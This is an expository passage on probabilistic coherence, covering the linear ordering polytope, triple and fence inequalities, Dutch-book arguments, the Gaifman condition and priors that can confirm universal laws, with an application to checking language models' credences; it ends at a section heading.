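With three people, these two limits are the only ones needed beyond the range from 0 to 1. The eight sets of yes/no answers to the three questions are the corners of a cube. Six corners are orders and the other two are circles. *Facets of the Linear Ordering Polytope* (Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt, 1985) shows the shape that remains after the two limits cut off the circles. It has six corners and eight faces.

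Suppose a model assigns probability 0.8 to Ana being older than Ben, 0.8 to Ben being older than Carla, and 0.6 to Carla being older than Ana. At most two of these claims can be true. A bettor who sells the model a one-unit bet on each claim at these prices therefore collects 2.2 and pays out at most 2, for a guaranteed profit of at least 0.2, or about 0.067 per unit staked.

A coherent model can give "a before b", "b before c" and "c before a" each a credence above 0.5, even though they cannot all be true. If the orders abc, bca and cab each have probability 1/3, then each of these claims has probability 2/3, and the sum is exactly 2. A tester who rounds these credences to "yes" would see a circular ordering and wrongly report incoherence.

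Circles of four or more people add no new constraints if the tester has a credence for every comparison. For four people, the triple inequality applies to the circle through a, b and c and to the circle through a, c and d. Together, the two inequalities limit the six credences to a total of 4. Since "c before a" and "a before c" contribute exactly 1, the other four credences add up to at most 3. But if the tester asked only about those four comparisons, there is no complete triple to check, so four credences of 0.9 would total 3.6 and exceed the limit without failing any triple check.

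### Why pairs are not enough

Suppose a model is certain that, in a pass-or-fail exam, Ana and Ben got different results, Ben and Carla got different results, and Ana and Carla got different results. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't, because the exam has only two possible results. A bettor who sells the three claims at a price of 1 each collects 3 and pays out at most 2, for a guaranteed profit of 1/3 per unit staked.

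Comparing the students two at a time doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the model also has a credence of 0.5 that each student passed. For Ana and Ben, its credences fit a distribution in which either Ana alone or Ben alone passed, each with probability 0.5. The same is true of the other two pairs.

Less extreme credences can fail in a similar way. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in each of the three possible marriages among Ana, Ben and Carla. Any two of these credences add up to 1, which is allowed, but all three add up to 1.5, which is too high because at most one of the marriages can exist. A check on the three claims catches this. In an ordering, the same kind of conflict can be spread over nine claims so that no check on triples catches it.

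### Six people who pass every triple check

The six people are a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 and b3. A model has a credence of 1 that each b comes before each a with a different number, which covers "b1 before a2", "b1 before a3" and four similar claims. It has a credence of 0.5 in every other comparison, including "a1 before b1", "a2 before b2" and "a3 before b3". All 20 triples of these people satisfy the inequality in both directions.

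| Three people | Number of triples | Sums in the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| All a, or all b | 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Both letters, no number repeated | 6 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Both letters, one number repeated | 12 | 1 and 2 |

The credences are nevertheless incoherent. The model is certain that b1 comes before a2 and that b2 comes before a1. If it is right, "a1 before b1" and "a2 before b2" can't both be true, because a1 would then come before b1, b1 before a2, a2 before b2, and b2 before a1, which is a circle. The same argument applies to the other two pairs of claims, so at most one of "a1 before b1", "a2 before b2" and "a3 before b3" can be true. Coherent credences in these three claims would therefore add up to at most 1, but the model's add up to 1.5.

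A bettor who sold only these three claims could lose money if one of the model's six certain claims were false, so the bettor sells those six as well to guarantee a profit. The nine sales bring in 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. If at most one of the three uncertain claims is true, at most seven of the nine claims are true. If two are true, at least one certain claim is false, which again leaves at most seven. If all three are true, at least three certain claims are false, which leaves at most six. The bettor therefore pays out at most 7 and keeps at least 0.5.

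Nine units are at stake, so the profit is 1/18 per unit, or about 0.056. Lowering each of the nine credences by 1/18 makes the whole set coherent, so no other bet guarantees a higher profit per unit.

Grötschel and colleagues call this pattern a fence. With k people of each letter, it has k² claims, of which at most k² − k + 1 can be true. Doignon, Fiorini and Joret, in *Facets of the linear ordering polytope* (2005), use an equivalent form that is closer to the argument about circles. In this form, the sum of the credences in the claims with matching numbers, minus the sum of the credences that each a comes before each b with a different number, must be at most 1. In the example, the subtracted credences are all 0.

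The fence is hard to detect because any eight of its nine claims are coherent on their own. If the tester leaves out "b1 before a2", for example, the remaining credences match an equal mixture of two orders. One is b3, a2, b2, a1, b1, a3, which makes "a1 before b1" and "a2 before b2" true. The other is b1, b2, a3, b3, a1, a2, which makes "a3 before b3" true.

### Where triples stop being enough

The fence refutes an earlier belief that triples were enough for any number of items. Grötschel and colleagues point to a supposed proof of that belief, which V. J. Bowman published in 1972. According to Doignon and colleagues, the psychologists Michael Cohen and Jean-Claude Falmagne independently found the same pattern in a 1978 working paper. Psychologists wanted to know which patterns of choice between two options could come from randomly varying rankings, while operations researchers were trying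 to find the best order for a list of items. It took them some time to notice that both groups were studying the set of mixtures of orders, now known as the linear ordering polytope. Fishburn's *Induced binary probabilities and the linear ordering polytope* (1992) surveys the subject.

Triple inequalities are sufficient for coherence if and only if there are at most five items, a theorem that Doignon and Rexhep credit to T. Dridi in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (2015). Reinelt, in *A Note on Small Linear-Ordering Polytopes* (1993), also cites a proof by Fishburn that they are sufficient for up to five items. Since every triple in the six-person example passes, the theorem implies that the probabilities for any five of those six people are coherent.

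Reinelt used a computer to confirm the complete list of conditions for six items, which has 910 inequalities. Thirty keep credences between 0 and 1, 40 are triple inequalities and 120 are fences. The other 720 are Möbius ladders, patterns of five overlapping circles in which at most eight of eleven claims can be true. Doignon and Rexhep collected counts showing that the list grows rapidly as more items are added.

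| Number of people | Inequalities if no ties are possible | Inequalities if ties are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 106 |
| 5 | 40 | 75,843 |
| 6 | 910 | no count listed |
| 7 | 87,472 | no count listed |
| 8 | at least 488,602,996 | no count listed |

When ties are possible, checks on triples become inadequate with even fewer people. Two students can have the same mark, so the credences in "Ana scored higher than Ben" and "Ben scored higher than Ana" may add up to less than 1. For four students, checks on three at a time can supply at most 42 of the 106 conditions: 12 that keep credences from being negative, 6 that limit the two directions of a comparison to a total of 1, and 24 for transitivity. At least 64 of the conditions therefore involve all four students. The five-person result doesn't cover exam marks, because they can tie.

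Checks on larger groups can also miss incoherence. Take eight people, a1 to a4 and b1 to b4, with the same certainties as before, but lower the credence in each of the four matching claims to 1/3. The credences about all eight people are incoherent because those four add up to 4/3, but any group of seven is coherent because it includes only three matching claims, whose credences add up to 1. The same construction works for every larger number of pairs k, with credences of 1/(k − 1), so no fixed group size is enough for every ordering. In this family, the hidden incoherence shrinks as the groups grow, with a guaranteed profit of 1/18 for six people, 1/48 for eight and 1/100 for ten.

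A short and complete list of conditions probably doesn't exist. Doignon and Rexhep explain this using the NP-hard problem of combining several rankings into the single order that disagrees with them least. The number of disagreements is a linear function of which comparisons are true, so minimising it over the linear ordering polytope is a linear program. If the polytope had a description whose length grew only polynomially with the number of items, P would equal NP. A very long list with a regular pattern could still exist, but a complete list is impractical even for simple comparisons without "and", "or" or quantifiers.

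### The ladder theorem

Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a preprint from September 2026, relates local checks to bettors who may each use only one permitted group of at most k claims. A permitted group is an instance of a rule of inference. At k = 2, it might be a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two wordings. Conjunction and transitivity require k = 3, and longer chains and quantified claims require a larger k.

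Dragonevskiy's "ladder" theorem states that the most such a bettor can be sure to win equals the largest distance from coherence in any permitted group:

guaranteed profit at level k = max over permitted groups S of [distance from the credences in S to the nearest coherent credences for S]

The distance measure is the same as for a whole set of credences. These bettors can therefore guarantee a profit exactly when the model's credences are incoherent on at least one permitted group. Raising k allows more bets, so the guaranteed profit can rise but never fall.

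The equality between guaranteed profit and distance from coherence applies to each group separately, because the payoff of a bet on a group depends only on which claims in that group are true. For a fixed group size k, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of claims, but checking them all can still take a lot of work. A hundred claims contain 161,700 groups of three and about 1.9 trillion groups of nine.

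Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the geometry is standard. Researchers in optimisation and machine learning already approximated difficult sets of mixtures by imposing conditions on small groups of variables. What Dragonevskiy claims as new is the correspondence between those approximations and limited bettors, together with its use for language models. On this account, a model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no bettor at level k can guarantee a profit above ε. (Dragonevskiy also uses such bettors to train models.)

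The theorem supports the equality between profit and distance, but calling the result "understanding" is a definition that needs a separate argument. An agent with limited computation can be fully coherent, although Dragonevskiy infers from the difficulty of checking full coherence that any such agent can be coherent only up to some level. For example, a model that ranks everyone alphabetically and answers every age comparison with 0 or 1 according to that ranking is fully coherent for any number of people and needs very little computation, though its answers are useless. The difficulty lies in checking credences that come from another source, or in keeping credences coherent while fitting them to evidence.

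The six-person example shows two limits to the theorem's protection. The bet in the example needs nine claims, but a bettor at k = 9 can make it only if those nine claims are on the permitted list as a group. A tester who lists only familiar rules, such as transitivity and longer chains, will miss the fence at any k. The protection also covers only bettors acting alone. If nine people each sold one of the nine claims and shared the proceeds, they would have a sure profit as a group, though none of them would individually.

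### When local checks are enough

Grötschel and colleagues observe that if every comparison has a credence of 0 or 1 and ties are impossible, answers that pass every triple check always form an order, for any number of people. Suppose such answers contained a circle of four or more people, and take the shortest one. If its first member comes before its third, skipping the second gives a shorter circle, which is impossible because this one was the shortest. If the third comes before the first, the first three people form a circle, which a triple check would have caught. The fence can therefore escape detection only because some of its credences are between 0 and 1.

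Local coherence also implies global coherence when the links between claims form a tree, a network without circles. Suppose a model has credences that Ana, Ben and Carla each passed, that Ana and Ben both passed, and that Ben and Carla both passed. If the credences about Ana and Ben are coherent, they determine a probability for each combination of those two results. Coherent credences about Ben and Carla do the same. Both sets use the same credence for Ben, so they can be joined:

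P(Ana's, Ben's and Carla's results) = P(Ana's and Ben's results) × P(Ben's and Carla's results) / P(Ben's result)

If Ben's result has probability zero, the combination gets probability zero. This distribution reproduces every credence in the set. A fourth student linked to just one of the three can be added in the same way, and repeating this step covers any tree of links. The construction can fail when a link closes a circle. If Ana's result certainly differs from Ben's, and Ben's from Carla's, then Ana's and Carla's results must be the same, so no distribution can also make them differ.

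Arranging larger groups in a tree isn't enough to guarantee coherence if neighbouring groups share two or more students. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 that each student passed, and is certain that Ana's result matches both Ben's and Carla's and that Dev's matches Ben's but not Carla's. The credences about Ana, Ben and Carla are coherent, and so are those about Ben, Carla and Dev. But the first set implies that Ben and Carla have the same result, which the second set rules out. Asking the model whether Ben's and Carla's results match would expose the conflict, because no answer fits both sets.

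Age comparisons that form a tree, with no closed loops, can't reveal a violation of transitivity. If a tester asks only whether Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carla, and Carla is older than Dev, all eight combinations of answers are possible, so any probabilities the model assigns to these three claims are coherent.

In practice, a tester will usually allow small violations, and these can accumulate. Dragonevskiy generalises a classical result, associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, to chains in which each inference may exceed its limit by a small amount δ. Suppose eleven people are listed from oldest to youngest, with a credence of 0.99 in each of the ten comparisons between neighbours. If every triple satisfies its inequality, the credence that the first person is older than the last must be at least 0.90. If each triple may miss by δ = 0.01, that minimum falls to 0.81.

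Some evidence from optimisation suggests that triple checks capture much of what coherence requires, even when they aren't sufficient. Grötschel and colleagues looked for the best order for the sectors in economic input-output tables. They first allowed any values that satisfied the triple inequalities, and for most tables the best values were a genuine order. But this result concerns the best solutions to particular problems, so we can infer little from it about how often a language model's intermediate credences would pass every triple check and still be incoherent.

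For small groups, a tester can avoid the question by running the full linear program on all the orders. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports that eight items have at least 488,602,996 conditions but only 40,320 orders, which software can handle. Twenty people have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the software would have to add orders as it needed them. Each time, it would search for the order in which a given set of bets does worst. This is the same NP-hard problem that Grötschel and colleagues' program solved for every table they had, the largest with 60 sectors, so a complete check may be feasible for far more people than the number of orders suggests.

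## Claims about an unlimited domain

In a finite domain, "everyone passed" is a conjunction with one part for each person. Suppose instead that an exam board numbers its candidates 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. "Every candidate passes" then has infinitely many instances, but sentences of first-order logic are finite, so no conjunction of instances expresses the claim. No real exam has infinitely many candidates, but an infinite domain is the usual way to model questions about "all ravens" or "every future user" that don't give a number.

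Coherence still sets an upper bound on the credence in "everyone passes". Let cₙ be the credence that candidates 1 to n all pass. As n grows, cₙ never rises and can't drop below 0, so it approaches a limit L. As in the finite case, a coherent credence in "everyone passes" is no higher than any cₙ, and therefore no higher than L.

The lower bound from the finite case does not hold for an unlimited domain. It relied on the fact that if not everyone passed, someone on the list failed. A proof uses only finitely many premises, and no finite number of passes implies that everyone passes. The axioms of probability therefore allow any credence from 0 to 1 in the universal claim, even when the credence in every instance is 1.

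### The Gaifman condition

The logician Haim Gaifman studied a stronger requirement, which sets the universal claim's probability equal to the limit:

P(everyone passes) = lim (n → ∞) P(candidates 1 to n all pass)

The matching rule for "someone passes" uses longer and longer disjunctions. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, proved that any coherent probabilities for claims without quantifiers, such as "candidate 4 passes and candidate 7 trusts candidate 2", extend to exactly one distribution over all first-order sentences that satisfies this condition.

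Such a distribution exists because each world is one way of filling in an infinite table that records every property and relation of the named candidates, and the probabilities of finite parts of the table determine a distribution over these worlds. There is only one such distribution because the condition replaces each quantifier with a limit, so applying it repeatedly reduces any sentence to claims without quantifiers.

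For example, suppose each candidate trusts each candidate with probability 0.01, independently. The probability that candidate 1 trusts none of the first m candidates is 0.99 to the power m, which approaches 0. Candidate 1 therefore trusts someone with probability 1. So does every other candidate, and "everyone trusts someone" has probability 1. The probability that the first n candidates all trust candidate 1 is 0.01 to the power n, which also approaches 0. The same is true for any other candidate, so "someone is trusted by everyone" has probability 0. (In a group of ten, both claims are very improbable.)

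The condition presupposes that every individual has a name. If "Ana" were the only name in the language, the condition would make "everyone passes" exactly as probable as "Ana passes". It would then give probability 0 to "Ana passes, but someone fails", even though this could happen. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) uses a sentence of this form to show that the condition conflicts with giving every possible claim a positive probability.

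In 1966 the logicians Dana Scott and Peter Krauss gave the condition its name and extended the theory to infinitary logic, where "and" and "or" can join infinitely many claims. In that logic, two assumptions behind the condition become explicit:

- **Everyone has a name.** A single sentence can state that each individual is candidate 1, or candidate 2, or candidate 3, and so on without end.
- **Probability is countably additive.** If infinitely many claims form a list and no two can be true together, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probability of an infinite conjunction is the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts.

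Someone who is certain that every candidate has a name, and whose credences are countably additive, must satisfy the Gaifman condition. Countable additivity gives "all the named candidates pass" a probability of L, and "everyone passes" has the same probability because the person is certain that there are no other candidates.

### Coherent credences that break the condition

Suppose someone is certain that every numbered candidate passed an exam and that a person with no number sat it and failed. They give credence 1 to each instance, that a particular numbered candidate passed, and credence 0 to the universal claim that everyone who sat the exam passed. Hutter and colleagues give a mathematical version. Its domain contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus a second chain of "non-standard" numbers that nobody can reach by counting up from 0. A property holds of everything in the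 domain except one non-standard number. Every instance is true because numerals name only ordinary numbers, but the universal claim is false because of the exception.

The condition can also fail when every candidate has a name. Suppose someone is certain that exactly one of infinitely many numbered candidates will fail, but gives probability 0 to each particular candidate failing. These credences satisfy the ordinary rules for finitely many claims. They give probability 1 to any finite group of candidates passing, but 0 to everyone passing. They are not countably additive, because the probabilities of the individual failures add up to 0, while the probability that someone fails is 1.

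This example refutes the claim in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) that a fixed domain of named individuals implies the Gaifman condition by itself. The proof uses a lemma that turns any credences over such a domain into a countably additive distribution. The lemma fails for the credences about the single failure, because no countably additive distribution over worlds in which everyone has a number matches them. The result is correct if countable additivity is added as an assumption, and Hutter and colleagues prove a version that includes it.

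If the only claims concern who passes, certainty that one unnumbered person fails produces the same credences as the case of the single numbered failure. Hutter and colleagues prove more generally that any credences satisfying the ordinary axioms come from a countably additive distribution over worlds, as long as some of those worlds may contain individuals without names. So the credences alone don't show whether someone rejects countable additivity or suspects that the list of names is incomplete.

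### What a finite set of answers can reveal

A tester can always detect a credence in a universal claim that is too high. If the credence is above L, it is also above cₙ for some finite n, so asking about the first n candidates reveals ordinary incoherence. The test may need a long conjunction. For example, if cₙ is 1/(n + 1), a credence of 0.001 in "everyone passes" is coherent with the answers about the first 999 candidates, but not with the answer about the first 1,000.

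Asking about individual candidates cannot, however, show that a model's credence in all candidates passing is too low, because there is always an untested candidate that could fail. Suppose a model gives a credence of 1 to each of the first thousand candidates passing, but 0 to the claim that all candidates pass. These answers are coherent if it also gives a credence of 1 to candidate 1,001 failing. If the tester asks whether candidate 1,001 passes and again gets 1, the same could be true of candidate 1,002.

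This generalises to any finite set of questions, including questions about relations and several quantifiers. Every coherent finite set of credences extends to a distribution that satisfies the Gaifman condition if infinitely many names remain unused and nothing is assumed about whom they refer to, except perhaps that they refer to different people. This follows from two theorems in Hutter and colleagues, one about when finitely many credences extend to such a distribution and one about adding new names. For first-order logic, there is also a direct argument.

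Coherent credences in finitely many claims are a mixture of finitely many possible combinations of truth values. Each combination is true in some world. That world may have too many individuals to list, but by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, the combination is also true in a world whose individuals can be listed. Names that don't appear in the claims can then refer to the individuals that lack names, without changing the claims' truth values. Every individual now has a name, so a universal claim is true exactly when all its instances are. Each such world therefore satisfies the condition, and so does a mixture of finitely many of them.

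Therefore, no finite set of answers to such questions can reveal a violation of the Gaifman condition unless the answers are already incoherent. But finite answers occasionally establish that the condition holds for a particular claim. If a model assigns 0.9 to both "the first ten candidates all pass" and "every candidate passes", coherence requires cₙ to be 0.9 for every n above ten, so the limit is also 0.9.

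### Chains and arithmetic

The argument about unused names fails when the language has a fixed way to name everything. For example, the only names for the dominoes in an endless row might be "the first domino", "the one after the first", and so on. Suppose a model is certain that the first domino falls and that each falling domino knocks over the next, but has a credence of 0 that every domino falls. First-order logic alone allows this, because it can't rule out extra dominoes that aren't in the row. But the two certainties imply that each named domino falls, so the Gaifman condition requires a credence of 1 that every domino falls. The model's answers about these three claims are enough to show that it violates the condition.

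Arithmetic is the most important case of this kind. Its names are the numerals, and its standard first-order axioms are those of Peano arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove that anyone who gives probability 1 to everything these axioms imply and satisfies the Gaifman condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

The proof starts with claims that a finite calculation can settle. The axioms prove the true ones and refute the false ones. The next step covers existential claims of the form "some number has property F", where a finite calculation can check whether a given number has F. If the claim is true, at least one instance is provable, so the claim has probability 1. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, and so does every finite disjunction of instances. The existential claim's probability is the limit of the disjunctions'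 probabilities, so it is also 0. Negation extends the result to universal claims, and the same steps cover sentences with more quantifiers.

Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, calculation can prove each instance, and the condition requires a credence of 1. If it is false, calculation can confirm a counterexample, and the condition requires a credence of 0. We therefore know that a mathematician whose credence is 0.95 violates the condition, even though we don't know whether the conjecture is true.

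Some credences that violate the Gaifman condition are coherent with the axioms. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency. A model can therefore assign a credence of 0.1 to the claim that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms, and still be coherent with them. But the axioms refute each instance of this claim, because a calculation can check any particular number. The Gaifman condition therefore requires a credence of 0. A tester who accepts that the axioms are consistent can detect this violation from a single answer.

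Mercier and colleagues describe a way to construct entire distributions like this. Starting from the axioms, they go through all the sentences in order and add each one unless it contradicts what they already have, in which case they add its negation. The result assigns 1 or 0 to every sentence, and a weighted average of several such lists gives intermediate credences. A formula of arithmetic can define these credences, but by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no formula of arithmetic can define truth in arithmetic. The credences must therefore differ from the truth somewhere, which means that they break the Gaifman condition. (Whether anyone could compute such distributions is a separate matter.)

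Adding infinitely many spare names to arithmetic would restore the earlier result. A spare name could refer to a non-standard number that encodes the contradiction, so the credence of 0.1 would be compatible with the condition for the enlarged list of names, though still not with the condition for numerals alone. Whether a credence breaks the condition therefore depends on which list of names the tester treats as complete.

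### Is it irrational to break the condition?

The simplest argument for the condition is that if the names cover everyone, "everyone passes" adds nothing to its instances taken together. Mercier and colleagues give several reasons for restricting the domain to a sequence of named individuals. An empiricist may hold that once every observation in the sequence has been made, no uncertainty about a universal claim should remain. Someone with more practical aims may accept that other individuals exist but point out that we will only ever meet those in the sequence.

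Breaking the condition also limits what a reasoner can learn. Suppose L is 0.9 but the credence in "everyone passes" is 0.5. After n candidates have passed, the updated credence in the universal claim is 0.5/cₙ, which never exceeds 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The reasoner therefore stays almost evenly divided, however many candidates pass without a failure. That is sensible if there might be unregistered candidates, but hard to defend if every candidate has a number.

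De Finetti rejected countable additivity as a requirement of coherence. A standard example is a lottery with one ticket for each whole number and no reason to favour any ticket. If each ticket has the same positive probability, enough of them add up to more than 1. If each has probability 0, countable additivity makes the total 0, although some ticket is certain to win. Countable additivity therefore rules out equal credences. It also requires some finite set of tickets to have at least 99% of the probability, even for someone who is indifferent between all the tickets. De Finetti thought a formal rule should not exclude such an opinion, and ordinary additivity allows it.

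His opponents can construct a Dutch book if they may place infinitely many bets. Against the reasoner with L = 0.9 and a credence of 0.5 in "everyone passes", a bettor buys a bet on that claim for 0.5 and, for every n, a bet that candidate n is the first to fail. The price of each first-failure bet is the reasoner's credence in it, which is the credence that all the earlier candidates pass minus the credence that candidates 1 to n all pass. When these prices are added, neighbouring terms cancel, leaving a total of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The whole collection therefore costs 0.6. If everyone has a number, exactly one of the bets wins and pays 1, so the bettor is certain to make a profit of 0.4.

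Nobody can place infinitely many bets, and any finite part of the collection can lose. If the bettor stops after the first thousand candidates and candidate 1,001 is the first to fail, every bet loses. The argument also assumes that infinitely many acceptable bets are acceptable together, which is a much stronger package principle than the finite one. Spreading a limited total stake over the bets doesn't help either, because the stakes on distant candidates must then shrink towards zero, which makes the guaranteed profit per unit staked zero.

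Accuracy arguments have a similar difficulty, because the sum of squared differences can be infinite when there are infinitely many claims. For example, a credence of 0.5 in each of infinitely many claims has an infinite penalty in every world. One solution is to give the claims weights with a finite sum, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose the claim that candidate n will fail has weight 1/2ⁿ, and someone is certain that exactly one candidate will fail but has a credence of 0 in each candidate failing. Their penalty is 1/2ⁿ if candidate n is the one who fails.

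No other set of credences does at least as well in every such world. If a rival set raises the credence that candidate 1 fails to 0.1, it incurs a penalty of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 whenever candidate 1 passes. The original penalty is below 0.005 if the failure is candidate 8 or later, because 1/2⁸ is about 0.004. Any other change also incurs a fixed penalty in worlds where the failure comes late enough, while the original penalty gets arbitrarily small as the failure comes later. A similar argument applies to every set of credences whose finite subsets are all coherent. With this type of score, accuracy therefore supports ordinary coherence but not the Gaifman condition, though a different score might give a different result.

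Hutter and colleagues mention the view that countable additivity is unnecessary because experience is always finite. They reply that results about limits are usually easier to prove and can guide the search for good finite methods. This gives a designer a reason to assume countable additivity, but it doesn't show that rejecting it is irrational. The Gaifman condition is easiest to defend as a description of a domain in which every object is known to have a name, combined with countable additivity.

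### Why universal laws can end up with probability zero

A widely used way of learning from experience gives every universal law a probability of zero. Suppose that each candidate passes with the same unknown chance θ, independently of the others once θ is known, and that all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. The probability that the first n candidates all pass is the average of θⁿ:

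cₙ = ∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1)

After nine passes, the probability that the tenth candidate also passes is c₁₀/c₉ = (1/11)/(1/10) = 10/11, an instance of Laplace's rule of succession. The probability that the next ninety candidates all pass is c₉₉/c₉ = (1/100)/(1/10) = 0.1. For the next m candidates it is 10/(10 + m), which approaches 0 as m grows. The probability that every candidate passes is therefore 0, both before and after the nine passes.

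Ordinary coherence requires this zero even without the Gaifman condition, because it keeps the probability of the universal claim at or below the limit, which is 0 here. More evidence can't raise the probability, because updating divides it by the probability of the observations, and zero divided by any positive number is zero. Someone with this prior (the credences held before the evidence comes in) can become almost certain that the next candidate will pass while remaining certain that some candidate will eventually fail.

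Under a cruder prior, observations don't even change the probability of the next case. Hutter and colleagues consider ravens, each of which is black with probability 1/2 independently of the others. After any number of black ravens, the next one still has a probability of 1/2 of being black, and some raven is certain to be non-black. Coherence doesn't require the instances to be independent, but the philosopher Karl Popper relied on independence when he argued that universal laws always have probability zero. He took the probability of a law to be a product of infinitely many independent factors below 1.

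Rudolf Carnap, whose systems of inductive logic also gave laws probability zero, replied that people who rely on a law need only be confident about the next case or the next few. This may be enough for someone deciding whether to book a room for resits. It is less convincing as an account of science, since a law that has survived every test would be no more probable than one nobody has tested.

### Reserving probability for the law

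The direct remedy is to give the law a positive probability from the start, an approach associated with Harold Jeffreys. Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 0.1 to the law that everyone passes and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over the values of θ. The probability that the first n candidates pass is then 0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1). For nine candidates this probability is 0.19, so after nine passes the law's probability has risen to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. It reaches about 0.92 after 99 passes and 0.99 after 999, but a single failure reduces it to 0 permanently.

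| After nine passes, the probability that | Independent, 1/2 each | Uniform prior on θ | Uniform prior with 0.1 for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| the next candidate passes | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| the next ninety all pass | about 10⁻²⁷ | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| everyone passes | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

All three columns are coherent. The second and third differ by only 0.05 for the next candidate but by 0.53 for the law, so a tester can't infer much about a universal claim from a single credence about the next case.

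The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed a more systematic remedy in the 1960s. His systems assign probabilities to complete descriptions of which kinds of individual exist. With the two properties "raven" and "black", there are four possible kinds: black ravens, non-black ravens, black non-ravens, and things that are neither. Since at least one kind must exist, there are 15 possible descriptions. "All ravens are black" is true in the seven that include no non-black ravens. If all 15 are equally probable, the claim has a probability of 7/15 before any evidence is considered.

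Suppose a reasoner then observes many things and sees every kind except a non-black raven. The only descriptions still possible are the one with exactly the three observed kinds and the one with all four. If non-black ravens exist, their absence becomes more surprising as observations accumulate, so the probability shifts towards the description without them. In Hintikka's later systems, an adjustable parameter controls how much evidence this takes. Carnap's systems, which give laws zero probability, are a limiting case.

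The results depend on the choice of properties. Each extra property doubles the number of kinds, and relations such as "trusts" need much more complex descriptions. If infinitely many laws exclude one another, no method can give them all the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. Some must have very small probabilities, and neither coherence nor the Gaifman condition determines which.

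### A prior that can learn every law

Hutter and colleagues ask whether a single prior can leave room for every law that a language can express. They work in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. Besides the ordinary axioms of probability, they impose two conditions on the prior:

- **The Gaifman condition** must hold.
- **The Cournot condition**, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, requires a positive probability for every sentence that is true in at least one "separating" world. In a separating world, whenever two properties or functions differ, they differ for something that the language can name.

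The Cournot condition must be restricted to separating worlds. If it required a positive probability for every sentence that is true in some world, separating or not, it could conflict with the Gaifman condition, as it does when Ana has the only name and someone else fails.

Hutter and colleagues then prove that these two conditions are exactly what learning requires, provided the language has no more symbols than can be put in a list. A prior satisfies both if and only if it can confirm every universal claim that is true in some separating world, which means that the claim's probability approaches 1 as the observed instances accumulate without an exception. The reason is visible in the formula for updating:

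P(law | first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances)

The Gaifman condition makes the denominator approach P(law), so the ratio approaches 1. The Cournot condition is needed because the ratio stays at 0 if P(law) is 0.

They show that such a prior exists by constructing one. They list all the sentences that are true in some separating world, choose one such world for each sentence, and give the world for sentence i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) sum to 1. The Cournot condition holds because each sentence on the list is true in its own world, so its probability is at least that world's positive weight. The Gaifman condition holds because all the chosen worlds are separating and the distribution is countably additive.

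A reasoner who already has credences in some claims can combine them with this prior. Among the distributions that match those credences, Hutter and colleagues choose the one closest to the prior in relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another. The chosen distribution keeps the prior's conditional probabilities given each combination of truth values for those claims, and changes only the probabilities of the combinations. With 0.1 reserved for the law, the earlier prior gives candidate 1 a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55 of passing. The law therefore has a prior probability of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, if candidate 1 passes, and 0 otherwise. If the reasoner's only given credence is 0.9 that candidate 1 passes, the new credence in the law is 0.9 × 0.18, or about 0.16.

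Confirmation also depends on which names the language contains. Hutter and colleagues deliberately leave out a symbol for "the one thing that …". If the language had this symbol, the phrase "the number that lacks the property" would name the exceptional number in the second chain. Observing 0, 1, 2 and so on would then not cover every name, and even confirming the law for every ordinary number might not bring its probability to 1.

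The existence proof also gives no useful guarantee about how quickly a law becomes probable. The order of the list is arbitrary, yet a law is guaranteed a prior probability of 1/2 if it comes first and only about one millionth if it comes thousandth. If the alternative is a uniform prior on θ, a law with a prior probability of one millionth needs about a million successes to become as likely as not.

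## What a reasoner with limited computation can achieve

The prior that Hutter and colleagues constructed can learn every law, but no computer can run or even approximate it. Much of the difficulty comes from coherence itself. A computer can in principle find every conflict in a finite set of claims about exam results, though the worst cases take far too long. But no program can give coherent credences to every sentence of arithmetic. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore looked for weaker standards that a computer could meet.

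### Why coherence requires logical omniscience

A theorem is true in every world that fits the axioms, so a coherent reasoner gives it a credence of 1. If the axioms prove two sentences equivalent, the sentences are true in the same worlds, so they must get the same credence. A reasoner who meets both requirements is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every consequence of the axioms.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, arithmetic proves it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. If the digit isn't a 7, arithmetic refutes the claim and the credence must be 0. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly choose 0.1, but that credence is incoherent whether or not the digit is a 7.

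This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a coin toss because a reasoner can work out the digit by thinking alone, but not how the coin landed. Probability theory was developed for uncertainty of the second kind, and it doesn't account for a reasoner who knows the rules of a calculation but hasn't had time to finish it.

The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that this makes the Dutch book test implausibly strict. A bettor can exploit the reasoner with a credence of 0.1 just by calculating the digit. If it is a 7, the bettor buys a bet on 7 for 0.1 and collects 1.

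### No program is coherent about all of arithmetic

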